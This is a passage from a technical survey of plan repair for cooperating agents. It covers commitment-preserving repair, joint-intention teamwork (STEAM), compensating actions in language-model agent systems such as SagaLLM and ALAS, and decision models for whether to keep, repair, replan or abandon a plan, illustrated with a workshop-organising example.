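| Room A on Wednesday, new speaker, Tuesday bookings left in place | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The organiser can set this goal only after learning that the speaker is relying on Tuesday morning. Cushing and Kambhampati assume that people who hear about a plan ask the agent to commit to the parts they need, and that the agent agrees.

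### Repair that reuses the same objects

Babli and colleagues consider agents that have no such list. Each agent makes its own plan, shares a few facts about where things will be, and then stops communicating. It doesn't know which of those facts the others have used. The repair system, C-TFLAP, tries to reuse the objects in the old plan, such as vehicles or keys, because other agents may be relying on them. If an object is no longer available, it prefers another of the same type. Babli and colleagues call this "plan commitment", although the agent hasn't necessarily promised anything.

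C-TFLAP scores a new action by its distance to the closest action in the old plan. To compare two actions, it adds 1 for an object that appears in both, 0.5 for a different object of the same type, and 1 if the actions are of the same kind. It divides the total by the number of distinct objects and kinds of action in the two, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, the old plan might have a driver load a package into truck 0 at a depot, and the new plan might use truck 2. The package, driver, depot and kind of action match, and the trucks are of the same type, so the total is 4.5 out of 6 and the distance is 0.25.

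The score for a whole plan is the average over its actions. In the paper's example, a five-action delivery with a different truck scores 0.27, and one with a different truck and driver scores 0.457. Both plans are at a plan distance of 10 from the original because every action has changed. Searching only for a low score can produce long plans padded with actions that resemble the old ones, so C-TFLAP alternates between this search and one for short plans.

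In another example, agent A plans to drive a van to a city, and agent B plans to use the van afterwards to reach a village that trucks can't get to. A's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A replacement driver could make A's delivery by truck in five actions, or fetch the van and use it in nine. The truck plan has the lower plan distance, 10 against 14. Fetching the van takes A about 88 time units longer, but leaving it behind delays B by 368.

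Babli and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three domains: deliveries, planetary rovers that share tools, and robots that unlock doors for one another. In every trial, something went wrong with the first agent's plan, and they recorded whether revising it broke the second agent's plan. They compared three methods: replanning (using the planner LPG-TD), stability-based repair (LPG-adapt), and commitment-based repair (C-TFLAP).

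| Domain | Method | Failures caused to the second agent | Average time lost by the first agent | Average time lost by the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Replanning | 17 | 34.7 | 415.6 |
| Deliveries | Stability-based repair | 16 | 53.5 | 745.8 |
| Deliveries | Commitment-based repair | 7 | 134.4 | 94.5 |
| Rovers | Replanning | 12 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Rovers | Stability-based repair | 12 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
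| Rovers | Commitment-based repair | 12 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Robots and doors | Replanning | 15 | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Robots and doors | Stability-based repair | 15 | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Robots and doors | Commitment-based repair | 0 | 65.0 | 0 |

Across the three domains, commitment-based repair caused 19 failures, stability-based repair 43 and replanning 44. However, commitment-based repair gave the first agent longer plans. Counting both agents' time, it beat replanning in 28 of the 60 trials, tied in 23 and did worse in 9. It can do worse when nobody needs the object that the first agent went out of its way to reuse.

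The failure counts are better evidence than the lost time. In one delivery trial, the second agent lost 780 time units with replanning and 1,663 with stability-based repair, although the first agent's new plan took equally long in both cases. Both agents in a trial used the same method, so some of that difference may come from how the second agent revised its own plan.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Each method used a different planner, so the planners may account for part of the difference. Babli and colleagues also designed the domains so that one agent could disrupt another, and the second agent usually relied on an object, such as a van or a key, which suits a method that reuses objects.

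C-TFLAP's measure works less well for the workshop. If each action lists the room, day and speaker it names, the plan with a new speaker scores 0.06 and the room B plan scores 0.21. The measure therefore favours replacing the speaker, as plan distance does, because one changed speaker counts for less than a room that changes in three actions. Babli and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all objects as equally important, and suggest giving more weight to those that matter to others. They don't say how an agent would identify these objects without being told.

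### Whether repair keeps commitments better

These results give little support for protecting other agents through repair that only tries to keep the old actions. In Babli and colleagues' trials, such repair caused one fewer failure than replanning, and in the warehouse, the planner that aimed for similarity broke more commitments than the one that replanned from scratch. Commitment-based repair did much better in two of the three domains, but in both, reusing the right object was enough to keep the other agent's plan intact.

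An agent that is given a list of its commitments may be able to keep them without repairing its old plan. The warehouse planner that received such a list solved each problem from scratch, and it kept commitments better than the planner that optimized for similarity to the old plan. C-TFLAP also starts from an empty plan and uses the old one only to score new actions. Neither study compared repair with planning from scratch when both had the same list of commitments, so it is unclear whether starting from the old plan would help further.

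## Repairing a team's plan without breaking commitments to teammates

In Babli and colleagues' trials, the agents stopped communicating before anything went wrong, so an agent whose plan failed could only guess which parts of it the other agent relied on. Members of a team can usually keep communicating. When one member's part of the plan fails, that member is obliged to tell its teammates, and the team then needs a new plan that all of them can carry out.

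### The duty to tell teammates

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described this duty in 1991, in their theory of joint intentions. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997), which applies the theory to software agents, repeats their example of a convoy. Drivers in a convoy share a goal, unlike drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by obeying signs and signals. If the lead driver hears that a bridge is closed and turns off without telling the others, they will keep driving towards it.

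Under the theory, a team is jointly committed to a goal if its members mutually believe that they haven't reached it yet and mutually know that they all want to. Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The members must also expect one another to keep the goal until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or pointless. One member will often find this out first. It may then stop working towards the goal, but it must make sure the whole team finds out too.

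An agent sets up a joint commitment by asking its teammates to take on the goal, and the commitment exists only when all of them have agreed. If the agent discovers after sending the request that the goal is impossible, it must tell the teammates it asked, even if some haven't replied and the commitment doesn't exist yet.

In 1993, Nicholas Jennings distinguished commitments from conventions, which are rules about when to reconsider a commitment and what to do as a result. A convention might let an agent drop a goal that it has achieved, can't achieve or no longer has a reason to pursue. Such rules are enough for an agent working alone, but a team also needs social conventions, which specify what an agent must do for its teammates when it changes its mind, such as sending them all a message.

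Jennings later built a system for managing electricity transport in which the agents had one joint commitment to the goal and another to the plan for reaching it. Tambe explains that Jennings separated the two because dropping each one calls for different actions. The team can look for another plan if its plan fails, but can stop work if the goal becomes pointless.

### When a message is worth its cost

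Tambe's work on teams began with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. At first, the developers wrote separate coordination rules for each situation, but these rules kept failing in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. Once, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another time, a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report. The developers could add a rule after each failure, but they could not predict the next failure.

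Tambe replaced these rules with STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on joint intentions. Each pilot's plan marks which activities belong to the whole team, which to a subteam and which to one pilot. A pilot can't begin a team activity until the team has committed to it, and can't end one without updating the team's shared beliefs. For example, a pilot who spots enemy tanks on the way home tells the others that the current flight plan is over and gives the tanks' position and direction, which they need to evade the tanks together.

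Sending every such message would be expensive, and radio traffic can be dangerous near an enemy. The theory requires the team to reach mutual belief, but it doesn't require a message if everyone already knows. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the risk of staying silent. Suppose a pilot knows that a team activity has ended. Let τ be the probability that the others don't know, Cmt the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and Cc the cost of a message. Silence has an expected cost of τ × Cmt, so the pilot sends the message only if

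τ × Cmt > Cc

If sending a message carries a penalty of 2 and miscoordination a penalty of 50, the message is worth sending when there is more than a 4% chance that the others don't know. In good visibility, the pilots don't announce that they have reached a point on their route, because everyone can see it and a mistake would do little harm. They announce enemy tanks even though the others have probably seen them, because missing them would do far more harm.

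Sometimes the pilot isn't sure that the activity has to end. If δ is the probability that it does, and Cn is the cost of a false alarm, the condition for announcing the end becomes

δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

Suppose a pilot sees a distant tank, with a 20% chance that it makes the route unusable and a 90% chance that the pilot's teammates haven't seen it. The penalties are 50 for miscoordination, 2 for sending a message and 30 for a false alarm. Announcing that the route is unusable would avoid an expected penalty of 9 (0.2 × 0.9 × 50) but add an expected penalty of 26 (2 + 0.8 × 30), so the pilot shouldn't call off the flight plan. It can report a possible threat instead, which helps the team less than a definite announcement but avoids the false-alarm penalty.

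STEAM rates the probabilities only as low, medium or high, and developers supply the costs. It estimates τ by assuming that pilots in the same place see the same things.

Tambe tested the rule on an attack mission with four pilots, under six conditions that included poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. A "balanced" team followed the rule, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team sent a message only when miscoordination would be very harmful. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. When a change in the radio channels got it past that point, the team left members stranded later in the mission.

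With more than six pilots, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time, partly because each team ran on a single workstation. On a second mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team sent fewer messages than the balanced team and succeeded with only one or two when the mission went to plan. When the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team's extra messages helped it cope, but the reckless team couldn't adapt.

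### Replacing a teammate who has failed

A teammate's failure doesn't always endanger the team's plan, so STEAM records how the plan depends on each role. Some activities need every role, such as scouting a battle position, which takes both the scouts and the pilots who wait for their report. Other activities need only one of several pilots to succeed. A role can also depend on another role, as when everyone flying in formation follows the lead helicopter.

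If the failure makes a team activity impossible, the repair becomes a team activity too, with the same duty to report progress. The pilots look for a teammate or subteam with the abilities the role needs. They rule out anyone whose current role is essential, since moving that pilot would break another part of the plan. The replacement announces its new role to the team and gives up any less important commitments that conflict with it.

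This method could repair a mission whose orders assigned nobody to scout, because another subteam could do the job. It couldn't replace the scout that crashed into the hillside, but the company recognised that the mission had failed and flew home together.

When teammates disagree in STEAM, they follow the team leader's choice. STEAM also needs domain-specific knowledge to decide who can fill a role, and separate repair methods for problems other than a missing teammate, such as tanks on the route.

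### Repairing a joint plan

STEAM mostly changes who does what. Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček (2012), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments*, instead look for new actions when a team's plan fails. Their main concern is the number of messages the team exchanges while planning. For a team of underwater robots, which communicate mostly by sound, communication may be more limited than computing time.

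Their plans are tables with one row for each agent and one column for each time step. Every agent acts at every step, though its action may be to do nothing. A repair problem consists of the original problem, the plan, the step at which the plan failed and the state after the failure. As in Saetti and Scala's single-agent version, any plan that reaches the goal is a repair, and the best one differs least from the old plan.

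Komenda and colleagues measure the difference between the old and new plans by comparing their tables position by position, which penalises delays heavily. If one agent's plan was A B C D and the new plan is X A B C D, the usual plan distance is 1, because only X is new. Their measure gives 5, because all five positions differ.

The planner separates public actions from private ones. An action is public if its preconditions or effects include a fact that also appears in another agent's actions. For example, unloading a parcel at an airport is public if a plane can pick it up there. The agents first negotiate a sequence of public actions, starting with a short one and making it longer if they can't find a solution. Each agent then independently plans its private actions between the public ones. A repair that needs only one or two public actions may therefore take much less negotiation than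 a new plan.

Suppose a team plans for one truck to take a parcel to an airport, a plane to fly it to another city, and a second truck to deliver it. The first truck reaches the airport but fails to unload the parcel. In the plan's six remaining actions, the plane loads the parcel, flies and unloads it, and then the second truck loads it, drives and unloads it.

Back-on-track repair finds actions that lead from the current state to any state the old plan would have passed through, and then follows the old plan from there. Here the truck only has to repeat the unloading. The team then carries out the six remaining actions, for a total of seven.

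Lazy repair continues the old plan, skips any action that has become impossible, and then plans the rest. Without the parcel, the plane can only fly and the second truck can only drive. The team then has to unload the first truck, bring the plane and the second truck back, and repeat the transfer. That takes nine more actions, for a total of eleven.

Lazy repair does much better when the agents' tasks are independent. If three rovers each have to photograph a rock and one fails, the other two can finish their work before the team deals with the missing photograph.

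Repeated lazy repair extends this method to plans that fail more than once. If a second failure happens while the agents are still following the old plan, they replace the ending they planned after the first failure, because it starts from a state they may no longer reach. In effect, they can finish what remains of the old plan before repairing all the damage at once.

Both methods can fail. A team using lazy repair may carry on with the old plan until it reaches a state from which it can't achieve the goal. For example, the plane might use the last of its fuel on the empty flight. Komenda (2013) also warns of this risk in *Domain-independent Repairing of Multiagent Plans*. Komenda and colleagues state that back-on-track repair always succeeds if replanning from scratch would, but their algorithm, as written, aims only for states on the old plan's path. If the second truck were wrecked, the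 team could never return to a state in which that truck works, so the repair would fail even if a third truck could deliver the parcel.

### When repair reduced communication

In simulation, Komenda and colleagues compared back-on-track and repeated lazy repair with replanning from scratch. In Logistics, three agents transport packages by truck and plane and have to coordinate often. The table gives the results when individual actions failed at random.

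| Measure | Back-on-track repair | Repeated lazy repair |
|---|---|---|
| Messages while planning | 59% (best case 36%) | 43% (best case 11%) |
| Planning time | 54% (best case 34%) | 51% (best case 12%) |
| Steps carried out | 96% (range 72–130%) | 81% (range 34–132%) |

*Average for each method as a percentage of the figure for replanning from scratch.*

Repair cut the number of messages by more than half in the better case, but it sometimes made the team carry out about 30% more steps (last row). A robot team with plenty of fuel and a poor radio link might accept this trade-off, but a delivery company probably wouldn't.

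Repair lost its advantage when the agents had less to coordinate. In Rovers, three agents need to coordinate only at the end of the plan, when they share a communication channel, and repair and replanning used about the same number of messages. In Satellites, where the agents don't need to coordinate, repair used communication less efficiently than replanning.

Repair's advantage over replanning also depended on the kind of failure. In a second Logistics test, the simulator removed one random fact from the state and added another, so a package might be somewhere else. Repair then lost its advantage, and larger random changes gave much the same result. Unlike a failed action, which leaves the team close to its old plan, a random change may leave the team far from every part of it.

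The planner could handle only plans with at most two points of coordination, so the Logistics result may not apply to long chains of hand-offs. It also put back-on-track repair at a disadvantage. The algorithm should look for a way back to any of several states in one search, but the planner had to try them one at a time. The gap between the two repair methods may therefore be due more to the planner than to the methods. The message counts cover only the negotiation during planning, not any messages the agents would have to send to discover the failure or establish the present state, which a central simulator handled in these tests.

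Komenda's dissertation adds a general algorithm that tries different combinations of the two approaches, keeping some of the plan's next actions, some of its last ones, or both. He also adapted back-on-track repair for a more realistic simulation of military missions, where he had to limit the search depth to keep computing time down.

Because the whole team takes part in these repairs, each agent's new plan fits with the others' plans. An agent that repairs its part of the plan on its own cannot be sure that the result will fit.

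### A local repair that breaks a teammate's step

Suppose two agents now share the work of organising the workshop. The room agent handles the venue, the refreshments and the invitations. The equipment agent has ordered a large display for delivery to room A at 8:00 on Tuesday and hired a technician to set it up there. When the venue withdraws room A, the room agent repairs its plan by moving the workshop to room B.

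| Agent | Action after the repair | Needs | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room agent | Reserve room B | Room B is free | Yes |
| Room agent | Order refreshments to room B | Room B is reserved | Yes |
| Room agent | Send invitations naming room B | Room B is reserved | Yes |
| Equipment agent | Have the display delivered to room A | Room A is reserved | No |
| Equipment agent | Have the technician set it up in room A | The display is in room A | No |

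The room agent checks its own plan and finds nothing wrong. The equipment agent finds nothing wrong either, because its model of the world still shows room A as reserved. Neither agent notices the problem until the driver arrives on Tuesday morning. The failure affects the delivery and the technician's work. Both depend on the reservation, but that dependency runs from one agent's plan to the other's, and neither agent has recorded it.

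In 1999, Wagner and colleagues distinguished conflicts between agents from conflicts inside one agent's plan. As Talamadupula and colleagues describe this work, agents resolve conflicts with each other by exchanging commitments. Those commitments can make an agent's own plan unworkable, and the agent must then resolve the conflict inside it. In the workshop, the room agent has dealt only with the conflict inside its own plan, between the lost room and the refreshments and invitations.

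A joint commitment to holding the workshop wouldn't require the room agent to say anything, because the workshop is still possible and worthwhile. Tambe recognised that one joint intention for the overall goal isn't enough to coordinate a team, so STEAM also requires joint intentions for the team's intermediate steps. If the agents had jointly committed to using room A, the withdrawal would make that step impossible, and the room agent would have to tell the equipment agent.

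STEAM's cost rule can still go wrong here because it relies on an agent knowing roughly what its teammates stand to lose. The equipment agent is very unlikely to know about the change, so τ is high. But if the room agent doesn't know about the display, it may set the cost of miscoordination close to zero and decide that a message isn't worthwhile.

Using Komenda and colleagues' distinction between public and private actions, the team could let each agent change its private actions freely but require a message about any change to a public one. The reservation is public because the equipment agent's delivery depends on its effect. The equipment agent would therefore learn of a change that breaks its delivery, even if nobody had told the room agent about the delivery. Some messages would be needless, since an action counts as public if a teammate could use its effects, even if the teammate doesn't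 plan to.

The message has to include the new room. If the equipment agent learns only that room A is no longer available, it can cancel the delivery but can't redirect it. STEAM deals with this by letting developers specify what information the next activity needs, such as the position of the tanks.

Once the room agent knows about the delivery, it has to decide how firmly to protect that commitment. Talamadupula and colleagues first described commitments as constraints that a new plan must obey, but they used soft goals in their warehouse experiment. No plan could obey the constraint "room A is reserved on Tuesday", because the venue has withdrawn the room. With a soft goal whose penalty is the cost of redirecting the display, the room agent could compare room B with other rooms and dates. A better soft goal would be to have the display ready in whichever room the workshop uses, since the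 equipment agent doesn't need room A in particular.

### Undoing what teammates have already done

By the time the message arrives, the equipment agent has placed the order and hired the technician. A new plan can't leave these actions out, because they have already happened. The team may need compensating actions, which reverse the effects of earlier ones as far as possible. For example, cancelling an order compensates for placing it.

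The idea comes from databases, where Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas" in 1987 for long-running transactions. A saga splits the transaction into steps, and each step that may need undoing has a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order, because later steps may rely on earlier ones.

For the workshop, this would mean cancelling the technician, then the display, and then ordering both again for room B. Compensating for everything is wasteful here because the technician is coming to the same building at the same time and needs only a new room number, and the supplier may be willing to redirect the display. A team that has recorded the dependencies can keep the booking and the order and change only the room on each.

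Compensation also can't guarantee a return to the earlier state. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and a guest who has read the first invitation may still go to room A after receiving a correction. Some actions, such as serving the refreshments, have no compensating action. An agent that expects its plan to change should therefore delay such actions as long as it safely can.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to teams of language-model agents. Because these teams often plan in prose, a program can't easily tell which of their actions are public. Bi's CASCADE (2026) addresses limited communication during replanning, while SagaLLM and ALAS, both systems from 2025, focus on restoring consistency after a disruption.

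SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, adapts sagas to language-model teams. It stores the state of the work outside the models' conversation, uses separate agents to check results, and carries out compensating actions when a step fails. Language models help work out the dependencies and organise the recovery, which programmers traditionally had to specify by hand. This saves programmers work, but a missed dependency could leave a teammate's step broken, as in the workshop.

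Chang and Geng found that language models working alone often violated constraints that linked different parts of a plan, or failed to recover from disruptions. SagaLLM did better on both counts. They tested the system as a whole, so its stored state and independent checks may have contributed to the improvement along with compensation.

ALAS, by the same two researchers, puts more weight on keeping the repair small. It logs each version of the work so the team can return to an earlier one, and it changes only the part of the plan that the disruption affects. Its rules for handling a failure include retrying the step and compensating for it. A separate checker that doesn't share the planner's conversation examines the result.

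Geng and Chang tested ALAS on job-shop scheduling, where several jobs compete for the same machines and each job must complete its operations in a fixed order. One late operation can delay many others, so these problems are a reasonable test of whether a repair accounts for its effects elsewhere in the schedule. They report that ALAS matched or outperformed the systems they compared it with, while using fewer tokens and less time. Its local repairs also lengthened the schedule less than recomputing the entire schedule did.

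Moving a job from Tuesday to another slot may leave a machine idle, but that is the only loss on the machine's side. The workshop's technician may have turned down other work for Tuesday, and the schedule's length doesn't measure that loss.

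## When to keep, repair, replace or abandon a plan

Before an agent repairs a plan, it has to decide whether to reconsider it, a decision researchers call intention reconsideration. This decision can arise even when every step still works, because a cheaper room or a new request may make a different plan better. If the agent reconsiders the plan, it has to choose between repairing it, replanning from scratch and abandoning it.

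### Why settled plans save thought

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that a plan helps an agent by limiting what it still has to think about. This matters because deliberation takes time, during which the world may change and undermine the agent's reasoning. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting, for example, only has to work out how to get there. They can ignore any option that would make them miss it, and can plan the rest of the day on the assumption that they will go. They lose these benefits if they keep reconsidering whether to go. Plans should therefore be stable, which for Bratman and colleagues means that the agent rarely reconsiders them, not that a revised plan resembles the old one.

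An agent makes its plans with incomplete knowledge, so it must sometimes reopen them. Bratman and colleagues propose a design in which a filter discards new options that conflict with the current plan, and an override lets some of them through for comparison with it. They call an agent "cautious" when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and "bold" when it carries on regardless. They illustrate both kinds of agent with Rosie, a robot that brings a replacement picture tube to fix a computer display.

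| What Rosie discovers | Does it reconsider? | Result | Did this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turns up the contrast and saves the tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, but deciding cost more than this gained | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned, after wasting time | No |
| There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse | No | Uses its own tube, as it would have anyway | Yes |
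| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Misses an easy improvement | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | No | Misses a small improvement but saves time | Yes |

No override can get all of these cases right. Making Rosie less willing to reconsider reduces wasted thought but causes it to miss more improvements. If an override could detect exactly when a change would be worthwhile, Rosie would not need to deliberate and could take the new option immediately. The designer can only choose a policy that works well on balance, such as reconsidering whenever there is an alternative to using an expensive tube.

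Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the override must take less computation than the deliberation it saves. An agent with practically unlimited computing power for its task could weigh every option every time. Cariani finds existing rules either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. He proposes that an agent reopen its plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect, provided the agent can check that respect with almost no computation. The workshop organiser, for example, could reconsider its room whenever another costs less than half as much. It might still keep the original room after considering everything else.

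### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such policies. An agent moves around a grid filling holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare bold and cautious agents, and found that commitment to a plan could improve performance.

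Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reproduced this finding in a more complex Tileworld, where the agent also needs fuel and earns extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. It measured effectiveness, which is the agent's normalised score.

The most committed agent was more effective than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was modest and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the pace increases, the time saved matters more. At still higher speeds, missed opportunities do more harm, and eventually both agents fail at nearly everything.

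In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge let the agent choose its own level of commitment while it acts. The agent estimates how much deliberating first would improve its next action, and deliberates only if this gain exceeds what it would lose through the delay.

In their Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach holes, this becomes a simple rule. The agent keeps heading for its chosen hole if

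distance to that hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent keeps going when its hole is 4 squares away but reconsiders when it is 7 away.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one, which never replanned before finishing its plan, and a cautious one, which replanned before every step. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. The bold agent was more effective than the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but less effective once the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent lost the most effectiveness, and the adaptive agent was about as effective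 as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed one, perhaps because its deliberation always took time. Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent an advantage by telling it how quickly the world was changing, which a real agent may not know.

### The threshold model

Tileworld agents only decide whether to reconsider. Tewari models the next decision by giving each of the three responses a payoff:

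Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R(d)

Replanning: V − c_P − σD_P

Abandonment: W

V is the value of the best plan still available after the failure, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than that best plan. c_R and c_P are the penalties for computing the repair and the new plan, and D_R and D_P are the plan distances of each from the old plan. σ is the loss per unit of plan distance to the people and agents who relied on the old plan. W is the value of abandonment. The depth d is the share of the remaining actions that the failure affects, directly or through dependencies.

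The agent should repair the plan when the damage depth d is below a threshold, and otherwise replan or abandon it. When nothing is damaged, repair takes no work and changes nothing, so it beats replanning. As the damage grows, repair takes more work, produces a worse result and changes more of the plan. The value of replanning stays the same, so repair's advantage shrinks steadily and, once gone, does not return. If σ is high enough, repair beats replanning at every depth.

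Tewari illustrates the model with a 30-action plan, with V = 40, W = 30 and c_P = 3. Solving the equations for three values of σ gives these thresholds:

| Price per unit of plan distance (σ) | Repair if the damage is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% of the plan | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% of the plan | Replan |
| 0.40 | 66% of the plan | Abandon |

An agent that has lost half its plan should therefore replan if there is no penalty for changes, but repair the plan if the penalty is 0.25. At 0.40, the new plan differs so much from the old one that the penalty makes replanning worth less than abandoning the plan.

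The paper, dated November 2026, is theoretical, and Tewari ran no agents. Numerical checks on thousands of random settings found no violations of the theorems, but these checks don't show how real agents behave. Tewari also compares the model with published experiments, including a travel-planning study, without fitting any of its parameters to them. He works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

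### How far one failure spreads

Losing room A affects the reservation and the two actions that depend on it, so d is 3/6, or 0.5. A failure of any other action affects only that action. If each action is equally likely to fail, the average number affected is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6, or 1.33. Tewari gives a general formula for this average:

1 + R/n

where n is the number of actions and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. The workshop has two such pairs, so the average is 1 + 2/6.

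The average number of actions affected by one failure depends heavily on the plan's structure. In a plan of 30 independent actions, one failure affects one action. If the actions form five separate chains of six, it affects 3.5 on average, and if they form a single chain, it affects 15.5. Tewari concludes that an agent with a serial plan should switch to replanning after fewer initial failures, and that planners should prefer parallel plans where the goal allows.

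But failures are rarely equally likely. The venue is more likely to withdraw a room than the organiser is to fail at printing badges. If the reservation accounts for half of all failures, the average rises from 1.33 to 2. The formula also leaves out possible substitutes for the broken action and dependencies that nobody recorded, such as the other agent's display delivery to room A.

### One price for every change

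The price σ offers an answer to how much extra the organisers should pay for room B. Suppose room B costs €60 more than the Wednesday plan and computing either plan costs about the same. Their plan distances are 6 and 8, so room B is better if

σ × (8 − 6) ≥ 60

or σ ≥ €30. Tewari's general formula divides repair's disadvantage in quality and computing cost by the difference in plan distance.

If the speaker would lose a €200 ticket, the organisers should be willing to pay up to €200 extra for room B. The two plan distances differ by just 2, so the model reflects this only if σ is €100. The organisers chose this higher price to protect the speaker, but it would favour replacing the speaker if the venue took back room A for the morning only. Replacing the speaker and meeting in the afternoon has a distance of 2, so the charge would be €200, compared with €600 for moving to room B.

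Tewari acknowledges that a charge proportional to plan distance is an approximation. He also considers a fixed charge for having people approve any revision. Repair and replanning both incur this fixed charge, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes abandoning the plan more attractive.

Penalising broken commitments would protect the speaker better, but a higher penalty might not favour repair. In Tewari's model it does, because he assumes that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning. But repair can break more commitments than replanning, as the warehouse experiment by Talamadupula and colleagues showed.

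### When replanning costs nothing

Tewari's most ambitious claim is that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that others rely on it. If c_P and σ are both zero, replanning always achieves the full value V. Repair still takes some effort and gives a worse plan, so the agent should replan after every disturbance, however small. Tewari expects language models to keep reducing the effort that planning takes, and recommends penalizing agents for the changes they make so that they don't keep discarding their plans.

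This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, under which writing a new plan takes no effort but repairing one does. But a language model that can write a whole plan with almost no effort can presumably correct one step just as easily. Tewari accepts that if small repairs take no effort and don't make the plan worse, the agent may repair minor damage even when nobody relies on the plan.

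The claim also assumes that replanning always succeeds. An appendix to the paper drops this assumption, and the risk of failure then becomes another reason to keep a plan. Suppose replanning in the 30-action example subtracts nothing from the payoff but fails one time in ten, and the agent abandons the plan when it fails. The expected payoff of replanning is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39, the same as for a planner that always succeeds but subtracts 1 from the payoff. An agent whose repairs always work should then repair damage to up to about 14% of the plan, even when σ is zero.

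In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent beat the one that replanned before every step even when planning took no time, and nobody relied on either agent's plan. Both agents headed for the nearest hole whenever they deliberated, which need not be the best choice over a whole run. Tewari's model excludes such choices by assuming that a successful new plan is the best one available. An agent with an imperfect planner may do better to finish its current plan than to make a new one.

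### Waiting, patching and rebuilding

In a second version of the model, disruptions keep happening. The plan still works but fits the world less well after each one, and the agent incurs a loss from this mismatch in every period. The agent can continue with the plan, repair it, replan from scratch or abandon the goal.

If every revision carries a penalty, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch. Suppose the penalty for a revision is 10 and two periods remain. If nothing else goes wrong, leaving the plan alone incurs the mismatch penalty twice, so a revision is worthwhile once that penalty exceeds 5 per period. If another disruption is certain in the second period, a revision now will help for only one period, so the agent should tolerate a mismatch penalty of up to 10. Tewari calls this tolerance "commitment hysteresis", meaning that the agent keeps following a plan it would not choose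 if it were starting afresh.

So more frequent disruption can make the agent more tolerant of a poor plan. In simulations of the longer-running model, this happened in 22 of 25 random settings. In the Tileworld, by contrast, the adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster. Both results can hold because change in the Tileworld can remove the agent's goal or offer a better one, whereas change in Tewari's model only makes the current plan harder to carry out.

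Each repair also adds to what Tewari calls "patch debt", an extra penalty in every later period that only a new plan removes. The cluttered Wednesday plan shows how this debt could arise. It still contains the Tuesday projector and speaker, which later repairs would have to work around.

Suppose each patch adds one unit of work to every period, and making a new plan takes ten more units than patching the old one. If the agent made a new plan instead of the first patch, it would need ten periods to make up for the extra work. After five patches, a sixth would bring the added work to six units per period, so a new plan would make up for its extra work within two periods. An agent that expects to use the plan for longer than that should make a new one.

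Tewari proves that every run of repairs ends in replanning from scratch if the cost of the debt can grow large enough to outweigh the extra cost of replanning. If the cost of the debt levels off below that point, repairing forever can be the best policy. The proof also assumes that every repair adds debt, but a repair that simplifies the plan could reduce it.

### Checking the damage first

To use these rules, the agent must know how bad the damage is, and finding out may take a lot of effort. Tewari shows that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. If the damage is almost always deep and replanning is better than abandoning the plan, the agent can replan every time without checking.

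Suppose the organiser hears that there is "a problem with room A". The damage is equally likely to be shallow, which would make repair worth 10 more than replanning, or deep, which would make it worth 6 less. Without checking, the organiser should choose repair, which is better by 2 on average. If it checks first, it can repair shallow damage and replan for deep damage, for an average gain of 5 over always replanning. It should therefore call the venue if making the call reduces this gain by less than 3.

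## How language-model agents hold and revise plans

Tewari's rules assume that an agent can identify the actions a failure affects and change them without changing the rest of the plan. Whether a language-model agent can do this depends on how the program around the model stores the plan. Four common designs differ in what they store and how much of the plan they let the model change.

| Design | Where the plan is | What triggers a revision | What the model receives | What makes it keep old steps |
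|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-and-observe loop | In the model's remarks between actions, if anywhere | Any new result | The goal and the record of events | Nothing |
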